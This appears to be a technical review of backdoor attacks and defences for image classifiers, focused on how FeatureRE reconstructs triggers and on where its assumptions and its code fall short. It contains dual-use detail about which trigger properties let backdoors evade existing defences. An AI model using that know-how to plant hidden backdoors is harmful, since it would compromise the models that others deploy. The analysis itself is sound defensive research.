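To score orthogonality, Zhang and colleagues take a batch of 1,024 clean and triggered images and compute the average gradient of the loss for each type. The score is the angle between the two averages. They count about 70° or more as orthogonal, following earlier work on deep networks, although the cosine similarity at 70° is 0.34 rather than 0. The score also compares two gradients of the loss in the same network, while the theorem compares a gradient of the output with the total movement of the weights.

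To score linearity, they use SHAP on triggered images to select the top 3% of neurons in each layer. They add random noise to the inputs of this subnetwork and fit a linear regression from changes in each layer's input to changes in its output. The score is $R^2$, the share of variation the regression explains, so 1 means perfectly linear. The score doesn't measure whether any feature takes a fixed value.

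The study covers 14 attacks, but the published scores cover 13 and leave out the clean-label attack. Several of them are new here:

- TrojanNN and Dynamic use patches.
- Reflection blends in a second image.
- DFST is Cheng and colleagues' style-changing attack.
- Lira adds noise that a trained network generates.
- Composite uses a combination of ordinary image features as its trigger.

The table gives the scores for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at epoch 100, next to the results of 11 defences. Three inspect a network for a trigger (Neural Cleanse, Pixel and ABS). Four try to remove the backdoor (Fine-pruning, NAD, ANP and SEAM) and count as successful here if the ASR falls under 20%. The last four look for poisoned samples (Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, Spectre and SCAn) and count as successful if they find at least half of them.

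| Attack | Linearity | Angle | Network flagged (of 3) | Backdoor removed (of 4) | Samples found (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.99 | 78.79° | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TrojanNN | 1.00 | 75.24° | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Dynamic | 0.99 | 73.83° | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Lira | 1.00 | 72.78° | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Blend | 1.00 | 72.63° | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| SIG | 0.77 | 72.16° | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| IAD | 0.99 | 70.72° | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| ISSBA | 1.00 | 69.96° | 2 | 4 | 3 |
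| WaNet | 0.82 | 65.44° | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| DFST | 0.79 | 64.47° | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Filter | 0.82 | 62.41° | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Reflection | 0.88 | 61.03° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Composite | 0.68 | 42.95° | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No backdoor | 0.47 | 42.27° | | | |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing defences are especially vulnerable to attacks with low orthogonality or low linearity. The results for Reflection and Composite fit this conclusion well. All three network inspection methods missed both attacks, and the best removal method, SEAM, left an ASR of 27% for Reflection and 52% for Composite. Only Spectre succeeded against either attack, finding 80% of the Composite samples.

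Low linearity is associated with failure mainly for methods that inspect the network. These methods flagged the network in 16 of 21 cases for the seven attacks with linearity scores of at least 0.99, but in only 2 of 18 for the other six. Methods that look for poisoned samples succeeded in 21 of 28 cases for the more linear attacks and 14 of 24 for the rest, a much smaller difference. Zhang and colleagues had instead expected linearity to matter less for methods that reconstruct triggers than for statistical searches through the samples.

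Part of the pattern may come from the triggers, since many of the highly linear attacks use fixed patches or overlays, which trigger inversion handles best. But ISSBA makes separate noise for every image, and two of the three inspections still flagged it. IAD has a linearity of 0.99, but none of the three inspections flagged it. All three did flag IAD on the traffic signs of GTSRB, so the result also depends on the dataset.

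The twelfth defence, weight analysis, trains a classifier to recognise backdoored networks from their weights. Zhang and colleagues tested it on three attacks, with 30 backdoored and 30 clean networks for each. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, was 1.00 for the patch attack, 0.84 for Blend and 0.62 for WaNet. WaNet, the least linear of the three, had the lowest AUC, but Blend had a lower AUC than the patch despite scoring slightly higher on linearity.

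The angle is a poor guide to whether removal works. The four methods succeeded in 27 of 32 cases for the eight attacks at about 70° or above, and in 12 of 20 for the other five. All four removed WaNet, DFST and Filter, which have smaller angles, but three failed on Lira, which has a larger one, and NAD left Lira's attack success rate at 100%. The angles for Filter and Reflection differ by less than 1.5°, yet every method removed Filter and none removed Reflection.

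Further experiments in the study help show whether entangling a backdoor with the clean task lowers clean accuracy or the attack success rate (ASR). When the patch trigger worked on only one original class, the angle fell to between 47° and 50°. Clean accuracy stayed near 94%, and the ASR on that class was between 92% and 96%. FeatureRE's argument doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to triggers that work regardless of what the image shows.

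A Blend network trained to keep its activations close to those of a clean network is a better comparison because its trigger worked on every class. The network had an angle of 58.63°, a linearity of 0.83, a clean accuracy of 95.12% and an ASR of 100%. Neural Cleanse and ABS both failed to detect the backdoor. An attacker can therefore lower gradient orthogonality without losing the seven points of clean accuracy lost in FeatureRE's stress test. Finding out whether the same is true of feature independence would require measuring it in the same network.

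### Perpendicular gradients and shared features

Gradient orthogonality and feature independence do not imply each other. Gradient orthogonality is a relation between directions in weight space, while feature independence is about which activations determine the output.

They come closest at a final linear layer. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, note that the gradient of a logit with respect to its weights there is just the vector of features, $z(x)$. But Zhang and colleagues' score uses gradients of the loss. With cross-entropy loss, the dot product of two such gradients at the last layer is

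$$\big[(p_b - e_b)\cdot(p_c - e_c)\big]\,\big[z_b\cdot z_c\big].$$

Here $b$ marks a triggered image, $c$ marks a clean one, $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, and $e$ has a 1 at the training label and zeros elsewhere. The product is zero if either bracket is zero.

The gradients for a triggered image and a clean image can be nearly perpendicular even when both images activate the same features. For example, suppose there are four classes and two features, with $z_b = (1,2)$ for the triggered image and $z_c = (2,1)$ for the clean one. Suppose also that the head splits its probability about evenly between the first two classes on the triggered image and between the last two on the clean image, so that $p_b$ is close to $(0.5, 0.5, 0, 0)$ and $p_c$ is close to $(0, 0, 0.5, 0.5)$. If the labels are the first and third classes respectively, the prediction errors are about $(-0.5, 0.5,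 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, -0.5, 0.5)$. Their dot product is close to zero, so the gradients are nearly perpendicular. Across a whole network, this can happen in many more ways, because positive and negative contributions from different layers can cancel.

The angle between the gradients can also be small when a trigger meets FeatureRE's assumption perfectly, because an image with the trigger still has the ordinary features of the picture, which can make $z_b\cdot z_c$ large. Zhang and colleagues' angles therefore can't confirm or refute FeatureRE's assumption.

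Zhu and colleagues also build on the two-task theory but stress that the clean and backdoor tasks are not always strictly orthogonal. Their method for removing backdoors aims for a change in features that is aligned with the backdoor and roughly orthogonal to the clean features. They describe this change as only a first-order proxy for a gradient at the linear head.

### Triggers perpendicular to the class signal

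A third kind of orthogonality appears in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of linear classifiers. The clean data come from two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and the inputs in each class follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and covariance $C$. The attacker adds $\alpha v$ to some inputs of the negative class and changes their labels, where $v$ is the trigger's direction and $\alpha$ its strength during training.

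The theory assumes that the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes. Formally, $v^\top C^k\mu$ must approach zero for every $k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ as the number of dimensions grows. For $k=0$ this means that $v$ is nearly perpendicular to $\mu$, and for larger $k$ the condition rules out indirect links through correlations in the data. Flynn and colleagues don't prove that triggers have this property, but to justify the assumption they point out that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, and that attackers don't design ordinary patches to match a class.

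Their proofs are about what follows from it. For squared loss, the average alignment of the learned weights with the trigger is approximately

$$h(\alpha) = \frac{P\alpha}{Q + R\alpha^2},$$

where $P$, $Q$ and $R$ are positive and don't depend on $\alpha$. The alignment rises to a peak at $\alpha = \sqrt{Q/R}$ and then falls. With a very strong training trigger, the poisoned examples are so easy to classify that a small weight along $v$ is enough, and a weaker trigger at test time then has less effect. Flynn and colleagues prove the existence of a peak for a wider class of losses, including logistic loss. For squared loss they also prove that the weights align better with the class signal as $\alpha$ grows, which improves clean accuracy, and that the most effective direction for a trigger is the one along which the data vary least.

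That last result is loosely connected to the backdoor subspace. Along $v$, triggered inputs have mean close to $\alpha$ and variance $v^\top Cv$. If $v$ is a direction of low variance, they lie close to the hyperplane $\{x : v\cdot x = \alpha\}$. So in this model, the strongest attacks give triggered inputs a nearly constant value in one direction. But that direction is in input space rather than among the hidden features, and it can combine many coordinates. The trigger is also a fixed vector added to the input, unlike a filter or a warp.

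ResNet18 networks trained on two CIFAR-10 classes showed the same three patterns, so the results may extend beyond linear classifiers. The theory covers only linear classifiers, and Flynn and colleagues leave networks that learn their own features to future work.

### Why a defence has to assume something

FeatureRE relies on an assumption that can't be proved, but this weakness isn't unique to it. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that every backdoor defence has to assume something about the data or the attack, because a trigger can be indistinguishable from an ordinary feature.

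They support this with examples. In one, they pasted images of hats onto pictures of cats in the training set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and left the labels alone. The labels were still correct, but adding a hat to other images now shifted the network's predictions towards "cat". In another, adding a tennis ball to an image could make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", so the ball acted as a trigger even though the network had learned it from unmodified data. Ordinary features may therefore meet the label condition in real networks too, not only in the small example of the previous section.

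Khaddaj and colleagues sort earlier defences by what they assume. Some assume that poisoned samples form separate groups in feature space, and others that the trigger is small or has a certain shape. Others assume that poisoned samples don't improve accuracy on clean data, or that the clean data contain enough strong, common features for a model to learn from without relying on rare ones. An attacker who knows which assumption a defence makes can try to violate it.

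Their own proposal is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let $g(k)$ be the network's average performance on examples with a feature when exactly $k$ training examples contain it, leaving out the example being tested. The feature's strength at $k$ is $g(k+1) - g(k)$, the gain from one more example. An effective backdoor has to raise $g$ from a low value to a high one, so its strength must be large at some $k$, though not necessarily the $k$ where a defender measures it.

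In each of eight CIFAR-10 experiments, the researchers trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data and measured how well estimated strength separated poisoned from clean examples. The AUC was at least 97% in seven experiments but only 60.9% in the eighth. In that experiment, with 5% of the data poisoned, each random half already contained so many triggered examples that adding one more made no difference. Training on random 30% samples instead raised the AUC to 99.34%.

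Strength is defined directly by the attack's effect on training, so the definition requires no claim about the geometry of activations. But measuring it requires the training set and training many new networks, so a defender who has only a finished classifier has to rely on an assumption about the network itself.

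## How FeatureRE searches for the subspace

FeatureRE searches for a backdoor subspace by optimisation, much as Neural Cleanse searches for a sticker. The defender needs the complete network with its weights, because the search overwrites hidden activations and computes gradients through the layers before and after them. The defender also needs a few correctly labelled clean images of every class, which Wang and colleagues suggest gathering from the Internet. They used ten per class for detection, or 100 images for CIFAR-10 and 430 for GTSRB.

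They also tried between 1 and 100 images per class. Detection accuracy fell sharply with fewer than ten, probably because the search overfits, finding changes that work only on those few images. Using more than ten made little difference. The search requires no poisoned images, and the defender doesn't need to know the target label or how the attacker planted the backdoor.

### The constrained problem

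The simplest approach would be to apply the Neural Cleanse objective to hidden features and look for any mask $m$ and pattern $t$ that make the head output $y_t$. But with $t$ free, the search could choose activation values that no image produces. FeatureRE instead trains an image-to-image network, the trigger function $F$, and calculates $t$ from the features of the images that $F$ produces:

$$\min_{F,\,m}\; \mathcal{L}\big(B((1-m)\odot a + m\odot t),\; y_t\big), \qquad t = \overline{m\odot A(F(X))}, \quad a\in A(X),$$

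subject to

$$\lVert F(X)-X\rVert \le \tau_1, \qquad \mathrm{std}\big(m\odot A(F(X))\big)\le \tau_2, \qquad \lVert m\rVert\le\tau_3.$$

Here $X$ is the set of clean images, $a$ contains the features of one such image, and the bar means an average over images. As before, $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss.

The first constraint limits how much $F$ changes an image, measured as the mean squared difference between pixels. The second limits how much the selected features vary across altered images, and the third limits the size of the mask. The search therefore looks for a slight change to images that gives a small group of features nearly constant values. Those values should also produce the target label when they replace the same features in other images.

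$F$ is a UNet, a convolutional network that shrinks an image to a coarse summary and then expands it back to full size. Shortcuts carry fine detail directly from the shrinking half to the expanding half, so a UNet can easily learn to reproduce its input with small changes. Because $F$ computes its output from the input, it can imitate a filter or a warp as well as a sticker. The objective only requires $F$ to work as a trigger, so $F$ need not closely resemble the attacker's trigger.

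### The algorithm

Wang and colleagues solve the problem by updating $F$ and $m$ in turn:

1. Choose a source class and a target label. Ten classes give 90 such pairs.
2. Sample a batch of clean images from the source class and compute their features $a$.
3. Run the images through $F$, compute the features of the results, and average the masked features to get $t$.
4. Stamp $t$ onto $a$ and compute the classification loss. If the images have changed too much, add a penalty for that, and if the selected features vary too much, add another.
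5. Change the weights of $F$ in the direction that reduces this total.
6. Compute the classification loss again, with a penalty if the mask is too large, and change $m$ in the direction that reduces it.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for 400 epochs, then test how often the stamped features produce the target label.

The classifier's weights stay fixed. Both updates use Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter.

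The table lists the settings in the paper next to the defaults in the code from RUSSS.

| Setting | Paper | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on image change, $\tau_1$ | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Limit on feature spread, $\tau_2$ | 0.25 | 1 |
| Limit on mask size, $\tau_3$ | 5% of features | 3% of features |
| Epochs | 400 | 400, after 100 of warm-up |
| Batch size | 128 | 256 |
| Learning rate for $F$ | 0.001 | 0.001 |
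| Learning rate for $m$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Required success rate | 80% | 90% |

With ten clean images per class, the search must either repeat images to fill a batch of 128 from one class or use a smaller batch. The code's example command for detection treats each label as a possible all-to-one target, so it runs ten searches for CIFAR-10 instead of 90.

The code's 100-epoch warm-up is missing from the published algorithm. During the warm-up, the code trains $F$ by passing the altered images through the whole classifier without stamping. $F$ therefore starts the main search already partly trained to make images that receive the target label. This matters because the constrained problem only tests the selected features of $F(x)$ in combination with the other features of clean images, not whether $F(x)$ itself gets that label.

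### How the penalties work

Gradient descent can't enforce a hard limit directly, so the algorithm adds a penalty whenever a quantity exceeds its limit. For the image change, the penalty is

$$w_1\,\lVert F(x)-x\rVert \quad\text{if}\quad \lVert F(x)-x\rVert\ge\tau_1,$$

and zero otherwise. The weights $w_2$ and $w_3$ do the same for feature spread and mask size. The penalty applies to the whole quantity instead of just the excess, so it drops abruptly to zero once $F$ gets back under the limit. From there, only the classification loss affects $F$ until it crosses the limit again.

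Wang and colleagues adjust the weights during the search, following Neural Cleanse, but don't give the rule. The code multiplies the image change by $10(1+r)$, where $r$ starts at 1 and later becomes the fraction by which the average change exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.15 and the change is 0.18. The first penalty is $0.18\times 20 = 3.6$. The change exceeds the limit by 20%, so $r$ then becomes 0.2 and the penalty falls to $0.18\times 12 = 2.16$. If the change later grew to 0.30, twice the limit, $r$ would return to 1 and the penalty would be $0.30\times 20 = 6$.

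The mask update can be worked through with the small head from earlier, which has the logits

$$s_{\text{target}} = a_1 + 3a_4, \qquad s_{\text{other}} = 2a_2.$$

Take a clean image with $a_1 = 0.4$, $a_2 = 0.9$ and $a_4 = 0$. The target logit is 0.4 and the other is 1.8, so the head gives the other label. Suppose that the images from $F$ have $a_4 = 1$ on average, and that the mask is 0.5 for this feature and 0 for the rest. Stamping moves $a_4$ halfway to 1, which raises the target logit to 1.9. The head now just prefers the target label, with a loss of

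$$\ln\big(1+e^{1.8-1.9}\big) \approx 0.644.$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to this mask entry is about $-1.43$, so increasing the entry would reduce the loss. Adam's first step is almost exactly the size of the learning rate, so the entry rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The target logit becomes 2.2 and the loss falls to 0.513.

If the whole mask is too large, the penalty adds $w_3$ to the derivative for every entry. With $w_3 = 1$, the derivative in this example is $-0.43$, so the entry still grows. With $w_3 = 2$, it is $0.57$, so the entry shrinks. An entry whose derivative was only $-0.2$ before the penalty would shrink in both cases. The penalty therefore removes the features that contribute least to the target label.

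### What each limit rules out

Without a limit on image change, $F$ could ignore its input and always output the same photograph of a cat. Its outputs would all have identical features, which would satisfy the limit on feature spread. The mask could select a few hundred features typical of cats, and stamping them onto other images' features might well make the network classify those images as "cat". This would work in many networks without a backdoor, and neither of the other limits would prevent it.

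Wang and colleagues measure the change on normalised images, after subtracting each colour channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For CIFAR-10 they use standard deviations of about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A mean squared change of 0.15, if spread evenly over the image, then corresponds to a typical change of about 20 of the 255 brightness levels. The code divides by about 0.25 instead, so the same limit allows about 25 levels.

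A small patch fits easily within this limit. The 3×3 yellow patch in the BadNets experiments changes nine of 1,024 pixels, which would produce a mean squared change of about 0.06 on an image with average colours and contrast. A filter that typically changed every pixel by 30 levels would produce about 0.34, more than twice the limit. For such a trigger, the search could only find a weaker version or something else that activates the backdoor.

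The limit on feature spread enforces the landing condition. Without it, $F$ could change each image differently and produce widely scattered features. Stamping the average of these features could still flip the label, even if no altered image had features near that average. The search would then find a separate adversarial change for each image, which is possible in ordinary networks.

If the mask is soft, the search could satisfy the spread constraint as written by lowering the mask entries of highly variable features. For example, a feature with a standard deviation of 2 and a mask entry of 0.1 contributes only 0.2, which is under the limit of 0.25. The code mostly prevents this by using a mask-weighted average, so lowering all the entries together doesn't help.

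Without a limit on the mask, the search could select every feature. Stamping would then replace all of the clean image's features, and the head would produce the same output for every image. The search would need only one activation vector that the head classifies as the target label, and such a vector exists for any label the network ever predicts. A low loss would no longer show that some features determine the output independently of the others.

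Wang and colleagues varied the three limits one at a time on 20 networks with IAD backdoors and 20 clean networks. With the default limits, the search detected 19 backdoors and gave one false alarm.

| Limit changed | Setting | Backdoors found (of 20) | False alarms (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image change | 0.05 | 18 | 0 |
| Image change | 0.35 | 20 | 3 |
| Feature spread | 0.10 | 17 | 1 |
| Feature spread | 0.50 | 19 | 2 |
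| Mask size | 3% | 17 | 0 |
| Mask size | 10% | 19 | 2 |

Looser limits gave more false alarms, as expected, but each difference was only one or two networks. They conclude that the method is insensitive to these settings, which is mostly true within the range tested. But every run used all three limits in some form, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one is missing. It also covers only one attack, IAD, and a limit that suits IAD might be too strict for an attack that uses a strong colour filter.

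### Flipping the label in a clean network

As the example of the small head showed, stamping ordinary features of a class can flip the label even without a backdoor. Suppose 25 of ResNet18's 512 channels each have a final-layer weight that is 0.3 higher for "cat" than for any other label. These channels contain 400 features, just within the mask limit. Raising all of them from 0 to 2 increases the lead of "cat" over every other label by $25\times 0.3\times 2 = 15$, which would probably be enough to make the classifier label nearly any picture "cat".

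The trigger function makes this harder, because a slight change to the image has to produce the stamped values. Turning a truck's features into a cat's usually takes a larger change, but clean networks can have universal adversarial patterns, which are single small perturbations that change the prediction for most images. $F$ could learn to add such a pattern. If the pattern also gave a few features similar values in every image, it would satisfy all three constraints.

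Wang and colleagues therefore finish with a separate filter, an existing method called symmetric feature differencing. It looks for a small set of features that, when swapped between two groups of images, also swaps their labels. The method is applied once to clean images of the source and target classes, and once to source images with and without the recovered trigger. If both comparisons yield much the same features, the trigger probably works through ordinary differences between the classes, and the filter rejects it. A planted trigger should depend on features that do little to distinguish the classes.

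Wang and colleagues mention the filter only in one sentence of the paper's appendix. They don't report results without it, so readers can't tell how many false alarms the three constraints prevent and how many the filter removes. The filter could also discard a real backdoor whose trigger consists of ordinary features of the target class.

The code from RUSSS has another safeguard that the published problem lacks. It calculates the cosine similarity between the average features of the altered images and those of clean images from the target class, and adds five times this similarity to the loss for $F$. This discourages $F$ from simply making images look like the target class. However, a real trigger also has to raise the target logit, which may require some similarity to the target class at the last convolutional layer. In that case, the term would also push $F$ away from the real trigger.

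### When the search flags a label

After the last epoch, the algorithm stamps the recovered pattern onto the features of clean images. If the head outputs the target label for more than 80% of them, the algorithm reports that pair of classes, and one reported pair is enough to classify the whole network as backdoored. With ten images in the source class, at least nine have to flip to the target label. The search used these same images, so the test doesn't measure whether the pattern works on new ones.

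Neural Cleanse's comparison of trigger sizes fails if every label is a target, as in an all-to-all attack, because no label's trigger size stands out. FeatureRE applies the same fixed threshold to every pair, so it can flag any number of them.

The drawback is that the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of pairs. If each of the 90 pairs in a clean CIFAR-10 network had an independent 0.1% chance of passing by accident, the network would have an 8.6% chance of a false alarm. The ImageNet subset in the experiments has 200 classes and therefore 39,800 pairs, so at the same rate a false alarm would be almost certain.

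The final test also doesn't check whether the solution respects the limits. Penalties discourage violations but don't guarantee that the search ends without one. The code keeps a score that takes this into account:

$$\text{score} = \text{similarity to target class} - \text{success rate} + \text{excesses},$$

where each excess is the fraction by which a quantity exceeds its limit. Lower is better. A search with a similarity of 0.2, a success rate of 100% and no excess scores $-0.8$. If the images have changed by 0.18 instead of 0.15, the excess of 0.2 raises the score to $-0.6$. The configuration sets a threshold of $-0.75$ for this score, so the released detector probably flags a label on the combined score instead of the success rate alone. By that rule it would flag the first result but not the second, while the published rule would flag both.

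### Two unclear points in the method

The paper's main text cuts the network at the last convolutional layer, but its appendix says the cut is at the penultimate layer. In ResNet18 these are the same place if the pooling step between the last convolutional layer and the final linear layer, which has no weights, isn't counted as a layer. If it is counted, the penultimate layer has 512 features instead of 8,192, and a 5% mask selects about 26 features instead of 410. The code cuts before pooling, as in the main text.

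The choice matters more for networks that end in several fully connected layers. Wang and colleagues also tested a network with four convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. In that network, the head is linear if it starts after the penultimate layer, which is the first fully connected one, but includes a non-linear step if it starts after the last convolutional layer.

The definition of $t$ is also unclear. It already includes the mask, and stamping multiplies it by the mask again, so the stamped features are

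$$(1-m)\odot a + m\odot m\odot \overline{A(F(X))}.$$

Masking twice makes no difference for a mask of zeros and ones, because $0^2 = 0$ and $1^2 = 1$, but with a soft mask it weakens the stamp. If a clean feature and the average from $F$ are both 2, stamping with a mask entry of 0.5 should leave the value at 2, but the formula gives $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$. In the worked update above, masking twice would raise $a_4$ to 0.25 instead of 0.5. The target logit would be 1.15, still below the other logit of 1.8, so the stamp would fail.

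The code avoids the problem by stamping each altered image's own features, multiplied by the mask only once, so the double masking in the formula is probably a slip in the notation. However, a search implemented from the formula alone would favour mask entries close to 1 more strongly than the released code does.

### Deciding which labels to search

Running 400 epochs for every pair of classes would take a long time on a network with many labels. Wang and colleagues shorten the search with the K-arm scheduler, an existing method based on the multi-armed bandit problem. In that problem, a gambler who doesn't know the payouts of several slot machines must divide a limited number of plays between machines that have paid well so far and machines that have barely been tried.

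The K-arm scheduler treats each label as a slot machine and each short stretch of optimisation as a play. It gives most of the time to the labels that look most promising, but makes some choices at random so that a label with a slow start still gets a chance. In a backdoored network, the true target should soon look more promising than the other labels, which then need little time. However, the scheduler may give too little time to a backdoor whose trigger takes many epochs to find.

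With the scheduler, searching a ResNet18 network took an average of 530.8 seconds (about nine minutes) on CIFAR-10 and 8,934.5 seconds (about two and a half hours) on ImageNet. The ImageNet search took 17 times as long, although the networks had 20 times as many labels and the images had 49 times as many pixels. The average time per label was about 45 seconds on ImageNet and 53 on CIFAR-10. The scheduler presumably cut most of the ImageNet searches short, but Wang and colleagues give no run times without it for comparison. Their machine had six GPUs, and they don't say how many each search used.

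## From the subspace back to an image

An attacker can give a classifier only images, so a feature pattern $t$ that flips the label is a trigger only if some change to an image produces that pattern. In FeatureRE, the trigger function $F$ has to make that change.

### Activations that no image produces

Neural Cleanse avoids this problem by searching over pixels, so anything it finds is an image that someone could show to the classifier. A search over activations may find values that no image can produce. For example, the last convolutional block of the ResNet18 network for CIFAR-10 ends with ReLU, so its outputs are never negative, but an unconstrained search over $t$ could choose negative values.

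Counting dimensions rules out far more combinations of features. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values (32×32 pixels with three colours), and the block has 8,192 features. The activations of all possible images therefore form a folded surface with at most 3,072 dimensions, and a random point in the 8,192-dimensional space almost certainly lies off it. This argument doesn't work for larger images. A 224×224 image has 150,528 pixel values, which ResNet18 turns into only 25,088 features. There are probably still many combinations that no image can produce, since related features tend to vary together.

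The head $B$ accepts any vector, including those no image could produce. An unconstrained search could therefore flip the label even in a clean network, by making an ordinary feature of the target class larger than any image could make it.

FeatureRE avoids such values by computing $t$ as an average over altered images, so each entry of $t$ lies within the range those images produce.

This doesn't guarantee that an image produces the whole pattern. If one altered image has the features $(1,0)$ and another has $(0,1)$, the average is $(0.5,0.5)$, which may belong to no image. The limit on feature spread keeps the average close to the features of the altered images. Stamping also combines the selected features of altered images with the remaining features of a clean one, and there may be no image that has both.

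### How the gradient reaches F

In the printed algorithm, the target label influences $F$ only through $t$. Take a batch of $n$ clean images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and a mask of zeros and ones. Let $g$ be the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the stamped activations, averaged over the batch. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights $\theta$ of $F$ is then

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial F(x_i)}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top} J_A(F(x_i))^{\top}\,(m\odot g),$$

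where $J_A$ is the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the pixels. Read from right to left, the formula starts with the desired change in the selected features, converts it into a change in the pixels of each altered image, and converts that into a change in $F$.

The vector $m\odot g$ is the same for every image in the batch, because the altered images affect the loss only through their average. An altered image that is still far from the target label therefore gets the same push in feature space as one already classified as the target. In the released code, the push can differ between images because the code stamps each altered image's own features. The mask also sets the push to zero for every unselected feature, so the classification loss doesn't discourage $F$ from changing those features in ways that favour another label.

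For ResNet18, one can write the push explicitly. Let $w_{c,k}$ be the final-layer weight of channel $k$ for class $c$, and $p_c$ the probability that the head gives class $c$ on a stamped vector. For a selected feature in channel $k$, gradient descent pushes in the direction

$$-g_k = \frac{1}{16}\Big(w_{y_t,k} - \sum_c p_c\,w_{c,k}\Big),$$

averaged over the batch. The factor 1/16 comes from the pooling step. The push raises channels that favour the target label over the labels the head currently prefers. It disappears when the head gives the stamped vectors the target label with near certainty, whatever label the altered images themselves receive.

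The two penalties on $F$ don't depend on the label. The penalty on image change compares pixels directly, without using the classifier. The penalty on feature spread goes through the feature extractor $A$ but not through the head. A term that required the altered images to get the target label would be

$$\mathcal{L}\big(M(F(x)),\,y_t\big),$$

and the printed algorithm doesn't have one. The released code trains $F$ on such a loss during its warm-up.

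### Whether F is a working trigger

Wang and colleagues define an attack by the condition $M(F(x)) = y_t$, but their success test checks stamped features instead of $F(x)$. The two can disagree. Take the earlier head with the logits

$$s_{\text{target}} = a_1 + 1.5\,a_4, \qquad s_{\text{other}} = 2a_2,$$

and a clean image with $a_1 = 0.4$, $a_2 = 0.6$ and $a_4 = 0$. Suppose that $F$ sets $a_4$ to 1, but also lowers $a_1$ to 0.2 and raises $a_2$ to 0.9. If the mask selects only $a_4$, the stamped features give a target logit of 1.9 against 1.2, so the test counts a success. The altered image itself gives 1.7 against 1.8, so the classifier outputs the other label.

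The test can also reject a trigger that works. In the previous example with this head, the attacker's trigger succeeded on every image because it also weakened $a_2$, but stamping $a_4$ alone failed on some images.

If the backdoor features are independent of the others, the missing term does no harm, because any altered image that lands in the backdoor subspace gets the target label, whatever else $F$ has done to it. Inferring a working trigger from a successful stamp therefore relies on the same independence assumption that FeatureRE uses to search for the backdoor. A defender could avoid relying on it by running the altered images through the whole classifier and counting how many get the target label.

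Success in the printed test doesn't by itself show that $F$ is a working trigger, let alone that it resembles the attacker's. The verdict that the network has a backdoor may be correct even if $F$ neither works as a trigger nor resembles the attacker's. But a defender who uses $F$ to make triggered images, for example to retrain the network on them with correct labels, needs those images to activate the backdoor.

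Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, do train the altered images to get the target label. They describe a trigger as a mask $\mu$ and a pattern $p$ in a space that need not be the space of pixels:

$$\tilde{x} = \phi^{-1}\big((1-\mu)\odot\phi(x) + \mu\odot p\big).$$

The invertible map $\phi$ maps the image to a space where the trigger is simple, and its inverse maps the result back. For a sticker, $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged. For other triggers, the search has to learn the map by training one UNet as $\phi$ and another as its inverse, with a penalty if applying both doesn't return the original image. Wang and colleagues then tested the recovered triggers on images not used in the search. The average success rate was 95.60% over eight attacks and 11 combinations of dataset and network. They acknowledge that a recovered trigger may differ from the attacker's, since a backdoor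 can also respond to similar triggers.

### Pictures of recovered triggers

One figure in the FeatureRE paper compares real and recovered triggers on ResNet18 networks with Filter, Blend and SIG backdoors. It shows nine randomly selected images in their original form, with the real trigger, and after $F$ is applied, along with the hidden features of each version. Wang and colleagues conclude that the recovered trigger is close to the real one in feature space, but they don't claim that the two are close in pixel space.

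The paper illustrates $F$ with nine images but gives no distance between the real and recovered features, so readers have to judge the similarity by eye. To assess fidelity, they would also need to know how far the real trigger moves the features. If it moves them only slightly, even an $F$ that did nothing would look close to the real trigger.

The choice of attacks also limits the comparison. Only one of the three, Filter, makes changes that depend on the image. The figure leaves out WaNet and IAD, where an image-to-image network should have the largest advantage over a fixed pattern.

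### Different images with the same features

A recovered trigger could look different from the attacker's and still activate the backdoor in the same way. A mask at the 5% limit fixes about 410 features, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Because ResNet18 is piecewise linear, $A$ is linear in a small region around a typical image. Keeping 410 features constant in that region puts at most 410 linear conditions on the pixels, so the image can still change in at least 2,662 independent directions.

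The objective doesn't determine which of these images $F$ should produce. The penalty is zero below the limit on image change, so two versions of $F$ that stay below it have the same loss if their altered images have the same selected features. Which one the search finds depends on the starting weights and the path of the optimisation. However, the linear regions can be tiny, so the alternatives may not look different to a person.

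Abad and colleagues claim that they do. They argue that a backdoor is a region of feature space that many visually different changes to an image can reach, and they call any such change other than the attacker's an alternative trigger. They say in their abstract that they prove alternative triggers exist, but the paper contains no such theorem. They assume that a real trigger is robust, meaning that it usually still works after a small random disturbance. This almost immediately implies that slightly disturbed versions of the trigger also work, but these would look much like the original.

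For triggers that look different from the original, they offer an interpretation instead. Networks compress images into fewer features, so several different triggers should be able to shift the features in the same direction as the original. This is plausible but hard to test, because at one point they define the backdoor region as all feature vectors that the head assigns to the target label. That region would also include the features of ordinary pictures of the target class and of any adversarial example that gets that label.

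Tests of the idea covered four attacks, three datasets and two kinds of network, 24 combinations in all. For each image, the method searched for a small change that gave the target label and also moved the features in the estimated backdoor direction. No colour value could change by more than 32 of 255 levels. The changes succeeded on between 63% and 100% of images and did better than the original trigger in 19 of the 24 combinations. For WaNet on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, the original trigger worked on 60.29% of images and the changes worked on 100%.

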